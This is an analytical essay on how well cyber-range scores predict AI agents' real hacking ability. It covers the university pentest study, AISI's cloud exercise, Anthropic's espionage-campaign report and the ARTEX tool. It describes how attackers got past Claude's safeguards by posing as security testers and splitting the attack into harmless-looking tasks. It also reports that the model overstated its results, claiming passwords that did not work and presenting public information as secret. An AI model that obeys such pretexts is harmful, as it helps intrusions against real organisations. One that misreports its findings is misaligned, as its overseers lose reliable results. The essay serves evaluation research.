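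An AI defender can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, but its responses still vary. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used a language model to choose each response, so the same intrusion could lead to different defences. A scripted defender is repeatable, but agents may find it easy to predict, and it can respond only to the attacks its programmers thought of.

Commercial security software can cause the same trouble without any person involved. Prinos and Brush tested AI agents that choose protective settings for a lab of eight machines. An automated tool then attacked the lab, and the agent received the results for the next round. Alerts from earlier runs accumulated in Microsoft's security product until it rated the machines as high risk. In later runs, the product locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the attack almost immediately, so several runs in a row produced very little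 data. An evaluator who missed the cause might have credited the agent with a perfect defence.

Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts and restore the machines after each experiment, although somebody still has to unlock the accounts by hand. This makes the runs comparable but less realistic, because in a real company the product keeps a record of earlier alerts. Even after the clean-up, the product is still a black box whose behaviour can change during an evaluation. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the attack tool, but that gives them no obvious reason to invent a fault that ruined their own early trials.

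Relying on outside platforms brings similar problems. In the practice network with 27 flags, 8 of 10 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 ended early because of lost connections or stalled tools. The platform's owner, Hack The Box, had already closed another service where attackers and defenders competed live, so nobody can repeat the studies that used it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training defensive agents, where researchers chose either abstract simulations that run at large scale or realistic one-off testbeds, and their results are hard to compare.

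*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* presents AI defenders as a way to keep ranges from becoming too easy, since attackers and defenders would benefit from the same advances in AI. But defenders that improve over time would make scores from different years incomparable. An attacker that succeeds in 30% of runs both this year and next may have improved a great deal if the defender also improved. To track attacking ability, an evaluator has to keep an old defender unchanged and run new models against it, even after it no longer represents a modern security team well.

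A practical compromise is to use a scripted defender for most runs and a human team for a few. Two runs against a human team are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they would show which alarms the team noticed and how it responded. The evaluator could then add those responses to the script.

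## Do results from simulated worlds hold on real systems?

Transfer is how well an agent's results in a test environment predict its results on real systems. To measure it, an evaluator would run the same agent, with the same goal and token budget, on a range and on a real network whose owner has agreed to the test, then check whether the range score predicted the real one. No published study seems to have done all of this. Partial evidence comes from authorised tests of real networks, the use of AI by criminals and spies, and the test accidents of 2026.

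### A paired study

Suppose three agents succeed in 80%, 50% and 20% of their runs on a range. The table shows two possible results for the same agents on the real network.

| Agent | Range | Real network, result 1 | Real network, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 15% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 20% |

In both columns, the agents succeed in 25% of real attempts on average. In result 1, every agent succeeds twice as often on the range as on the real network, but the range ranks the agents correctly, so the evaluator could predict real scores by halving range scores. In result 2, the best agent on the range is the worst on the real network, and no simple correction would help. One network can't show which pattern is typical, so the study would need several real networks, each paired with a range that resembles it.

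It would also need many runs. Reliably distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 25% one takes about 150 runs of each agent. If a run lasts 15 hours, roughly GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, that is 2,250 hours per agent, or more than three months of continuous running. An evaluator can run copies of a range in parallel, but a university or company has only one live network, which people are using.

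### Why owners rarely agree

A company can authorise an attack only on its own systems, but its email may run on a cloud provider's machines and its payroll on a supplier's. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, put such outside systems off limits when they tested agents on a large university's computer science networks.

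Even a careful test can do damage. A broad scan can slow a service as badly as a deliberate attack, a test of a database flaw can change or delete records, and a successful break-in can expose personal data. Lin and colleagues had a researcher watching each agent at all times, ready to stop it, while the university's IT staff monitored the network, and no agent left the permitted area.

The target also changes. The university looks for weaknesses every month, and its IT staff fixed the ones the study found. The owner could give every agent an identical network only by leaving known weaknesses unfixed until the last run, which no responsible owner should do for 150 runs.

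### Ten professionals and a university network

Lin and colleagues' study provides the most direct evidence about agents on a working network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, and every participant got an ordinary student account. Ten professional testers worked for up to ten hours each. The agents included ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate component checks their findings.

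The score for each weakness combined 1 to 8 points for seriousness with points for how hard it was to find and exploit. A version of ARTEMIS that used several models came second overall, behind one human, and nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were valid. Its ranking doesn't depend much on the scoring formula, since it would have come second on seriousness alone and third on difficulty alone.

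A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 came seventh and cost $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the version that came second and about $60 for a professional. The study's findings that an agent can beat most professionals and that an agent can cost under a third as much as a professional are therefore about different agents.

Lin and colleagues also ran the GPT-5 version on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The table compares agents on the puzzles and on the university network.

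| Agent | Cybench puzzles solved | Score on the university network |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 |

With GPT-5, the ARTEMIS and CyAgent scaffolds scored nearly the same on the puzzles, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high on the real network. CyAgent did better with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 on the puzzles but slightly worse on the real network. Each agent had only one live run, so the small live gap between the two models could be luck. The live gap between the scaffolds is probably too large for that, and a plausible cause is that CyAgent stopped after less than two hours while ARTEMIS kept going. Short puzzles barely test whether an agent can keep working, but a long exercise in a cyber range does, so it would probably have predicted the live results better.

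The agents' results also depended on details that a range designer might not think to include. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it handled such pages badly. However, ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose login page the professionals' browsers refused to load. A range would need both graphical tools and old servers to reveal both differences.

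Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four weaknesses it had missed, and it found each at least once. They concluded that it had trouble recognising weaknesses, not exploiting them. In the Fudan networks, by contrast, the best agent missed more than half of the targets even with a list of the weaknesses.

The network was real, but its IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. Agents had the same advantage on AISI's ranges. Lin and colleagues hope to build runnable copies of such environments, which would make it possible to compare agents' performance on a real network and on a copy of it.

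### AISI attacks its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to attack the institute's own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The models worked on a staging copy with the same defences as the live platform but no real data or users. They started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data.

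One model found a way to do so for less than £150 in tokens. The route combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted the flaw, which also existed in the platform that researchers were using. AISI has since fixed it.

The attack matters for transfer because it required combining several small weaknesses into one intrusion, the skill that ranges are supposed to test. It also took place in the cloud, which Zero Energy leaves out. But AISI doesn't give a success rate or compare the models' results with their range scores, so the exercise shows that such an attack can happen but not how often.

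In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one picked up some of it, including repeated attempts to use login credentials. An organisation that believes its network is monitored may therefore have only the kind of system that flagged nothing.

### The first large campaign

Real attacks provide evidence that authorised tests can't, because the victims haven't prepared for a test or told their defenders to stand aside. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government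 agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The attackers told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit a weakness or using stolen passwords.

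The percentage is less precise than it looks. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. The pace reached several operations per second, which is strong evidence that software was carrying out the attack, but ordinary scanning tools also work faster than people. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. People's share would be much larger if measured by decisions, because they controlled whether the attack went ahead.

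*Sovereign by necessity?* cites independent analysts who found the campaign's tools unsophisticated and mostly open-source, and thought its novelty lay in coordination and volume. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results. None of this contradicts Anthropic's account, but it makes the campaign poor evidence for what an agent could have done alone.

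The campaign is better evidence about the limits of range scores. The same paper reports that in March 2026, six months after the campaign, the National Cyber Security Centre found that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. So models that couldn't finish the simulated attack had already helped people break into real organisations.

### ARTEX

By the second half of 2026, attackers no longer had to build their own framework. In July, a Chinese engineer released ARTEX, an AI hacking tool for authorised testing that takes a goal in plain language and passes it to agents running on an outside model. The FBI warned about it on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

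Some reports give both the number of targets and the number of known victims, which is enough to calculate a rough success rate. The figures below come from iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

| Campaign | Targets | Known victims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations | At least 9 | About 4% |
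| Customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 | About 7% |

Both rates are uncertain. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Vapor Panda breached about 140 targets in 11 days, though it may be counting something other than organisations. It also reports that the ConnectWise attack gave access to more than 2,250 customers, whereas NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes these as attempted sign-ins. A range's evaluator knows exactly how many runs succeeded, but nobody outside the attacking group knows this about a real campaign. Break-ins that victims haven't noticed don't appear in any count.

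These rates are far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 on Zero Energy, but the comparison isn't fair to either side. The attackers had to get in from outside and usually ran cheap models, though they could choose organisations that looked weak. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on attackers' machines, partly because they rarely refuse work presented as penetration testing.

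An attacker with many targets doesn't need a high success rate. An agent that gets into 1% of networks will break into about ten of every thousand it tries. A range that measures whether an agent can reliably defeat one network is useful to a bank that expects a determined attacker, but its results understate what the same agent could do to a country's small firms.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its own warning on 30 November. It had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA said the tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they look for. If so, ranges built around ordinary weaknesses test the right things for most current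 attacks, while Zero Energy is a better test of what may come next.

### Did any of these attacks reach machinery?

The FBI's list of targeted sectors includes energy and manufacturing, but an attack on an energy company may reach only its email. The thefts and break-ins the FBI highlighted involved personal data and customer accounts, not pumps or power lines.

In November 2026, cyberattacks knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had used "a Chinese model" to carry them out. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Even if he is right, the model might have written a deceptive email or controlled the refrigeration itself, and only the second would be useful evidence about whether results from industrial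 ranges hold on real systems.

Engadget says that an "AI-powered hack" preceded days of disruption to some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. That label leaves unclear which steps the AI carried out. To provide evidence about whether simulated results hold on real systems, investigators would need to list the steps in an attack and who or what performed each one, much as AISI does for The Last Ones.

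The 2026 test incidents are better documented because the evaluators kept transcripts. The incidents show that agents can break into weak real systems with basic methods such as guessing passwords. But Anthropic searched for successful break-ins, which doesn't give a reliable count of failed attempts on real systems, so the incidents can't provide a success rate either.

### A floor, or no proof?

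AISI calls its results on Zero Energy a floor, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help might improve on them. In the Mythos Preview tests, performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it.

There is good evidence that scaffolds can greatly improve the performance of weaker models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen tested how far 18 models could get through an intrusion unaided, and only Claude Mythos finished. The 15th-ranked model matched Mythos when the firm gave it a scaffold built for attacks. The article describes the target as "a live corporate network", which could mean either a working company's network or a laboratory one, so the result is stronger evidence about scaffolds than about whether simulated results hold on real systems. Axios'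 *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that a company selling AI attack testing said its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and help from human experts.

On Zero Energy, though, GPT-6.2 Astra already succeeded every time. A better scaffold could make it faster or cheaper but couldn't raise its score. For that model, the floor argument is a prediction that it could defeat harder networks, and nobody has tested that prediction by changing the range.

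Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves, given the security practices the centre commonly sees. He doesn't see the result as proof that hardened organisations would be compromised.

The two positions are compatible because AISI's floor concerns the most a model can do on a particular simulated network, while Haigh's point concerns how many real organisations would fall to that model.

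According to Mathur, AISI lists three barriers between a result on a range and a real attack: the model's safeguards, the need to get into the network, and the need to avoid its defenders or act faster than they do. The ARTEX attacks suggest that all three are weak at poorly defended organisations. Attackers avoided safeguards by choosing models that had few, and they got in through neglected systems such as supplier portals. The FBI says ARTEX creates noisy traffic that may trigger alarms, but that defenders have little time to respond.

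A hardened network may give defenders more time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than 15 hours, five times as long as the fastest ARTEX intrusions. According to Diario TI, Haigh said such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. A company might stop one if it has staff on duty overnight, but probably not if they read the alerts the next morning.

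Success on an easy range also doesn't guarantee success against well-protected software. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company once in ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the model never got its own code to run, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

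The evidence therefore gives much stronger support to Haigh's claim that some organisations are vulnerable than to any claim about organisations with good security teams. AISI's lower bound is a reason to expect that more organisations are vulnerable than its tests suggest, but there is still no evidence of how many more.

### Why failing a range is weak reassurance

An agent can fail on a range for reasons that wouldn't stop it elsewhere. In Lin and colleagues' study, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task and found nothing. The version of ARTEMIS that came second used the same model for its sub-agents, didn't refuse, and found nine real weaknesses. An evaluator who tested the model only in Claude Code would have given it a score of zero.

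A simple calculation shows how much a failure should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent could break into an ordinary company. If it could, it would still fail the range 40% of the time, because of a small budget or an unsuitable scaffold. If it couldn't, it would always fail. After one failure, the chance that the agent is capable of the real attack is

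(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 29%.

That is lower than 50% but hardly reassuring. If a generous budget and a good scaffold cut the 40% to 5%, the chance after a failure falls to about 5%. A failure is therefore stronger evidence when the evaluator has tried harder to help the agent succeed. AISI warns that measuring cyber ability accurately will probably take much larger token budgets than people commonly assume.

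Real networks may also offer more routes to an attacker's goal than a range does. Suppose a range has one route, and an agent has a 5% chance of finding it. If a real network had 30 independent, equally difficult routes, the agent's chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The true figure would be lower because real weaknesses are rarely independent, since one careless administrator may cause many of them. But a small, tidy range can still make an agent look much less dangerous than it would be on a large, neglected network.

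### Industrial, financial and social settings

Evidence that company ranges predict real intrusions wouldn't show that simulated factories, banks or social networks predict what happens in real ones, because success in those settings depends on different things.

For industrial systems, Zhou and colleagues took a first step by comparing software controllers with real ones. The next step would be to compare their laboratory set-up with a complete plant. An owner might allow this at a plant that is about to close, where a damaged pump would matter little, but the tanks would have to be free of anything dangerous.

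Mock banks reproduce payments exactly, but the crimes around a payment are harder to copy. Attackers used ARTEX against South Korean banks to steal personal data on about 67,000 people, which was an attack on the banks' computers, not on the rules for moving money. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon saw attackers use real-time deepfakes, or fake live video, to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. A mock bank that is only a table of accounts has no identity check to fool. Evaluators could test whether results carry over by giving an agent real accounts holding small sums of the evaluators' own money, with the bank's consent, and running the same tasks on a mock copy. Vending-Bench and Project Vend come closest to such a pair for running a business, but they differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

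Social settings have the least evidence, although a paired study would be cheap. Volunteers could agree in advance that a fake fraudster might contact them within the next few months. The evaluator would run the same agent against them and against simulated victims, repeating the simulation with several models playing the victims. The volunteers would probably be warier than the public because they had signed up, but the results would at least show which simulated victims behave most like people. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, changing only the model that played the victims changed the fraud rate elevenfold.
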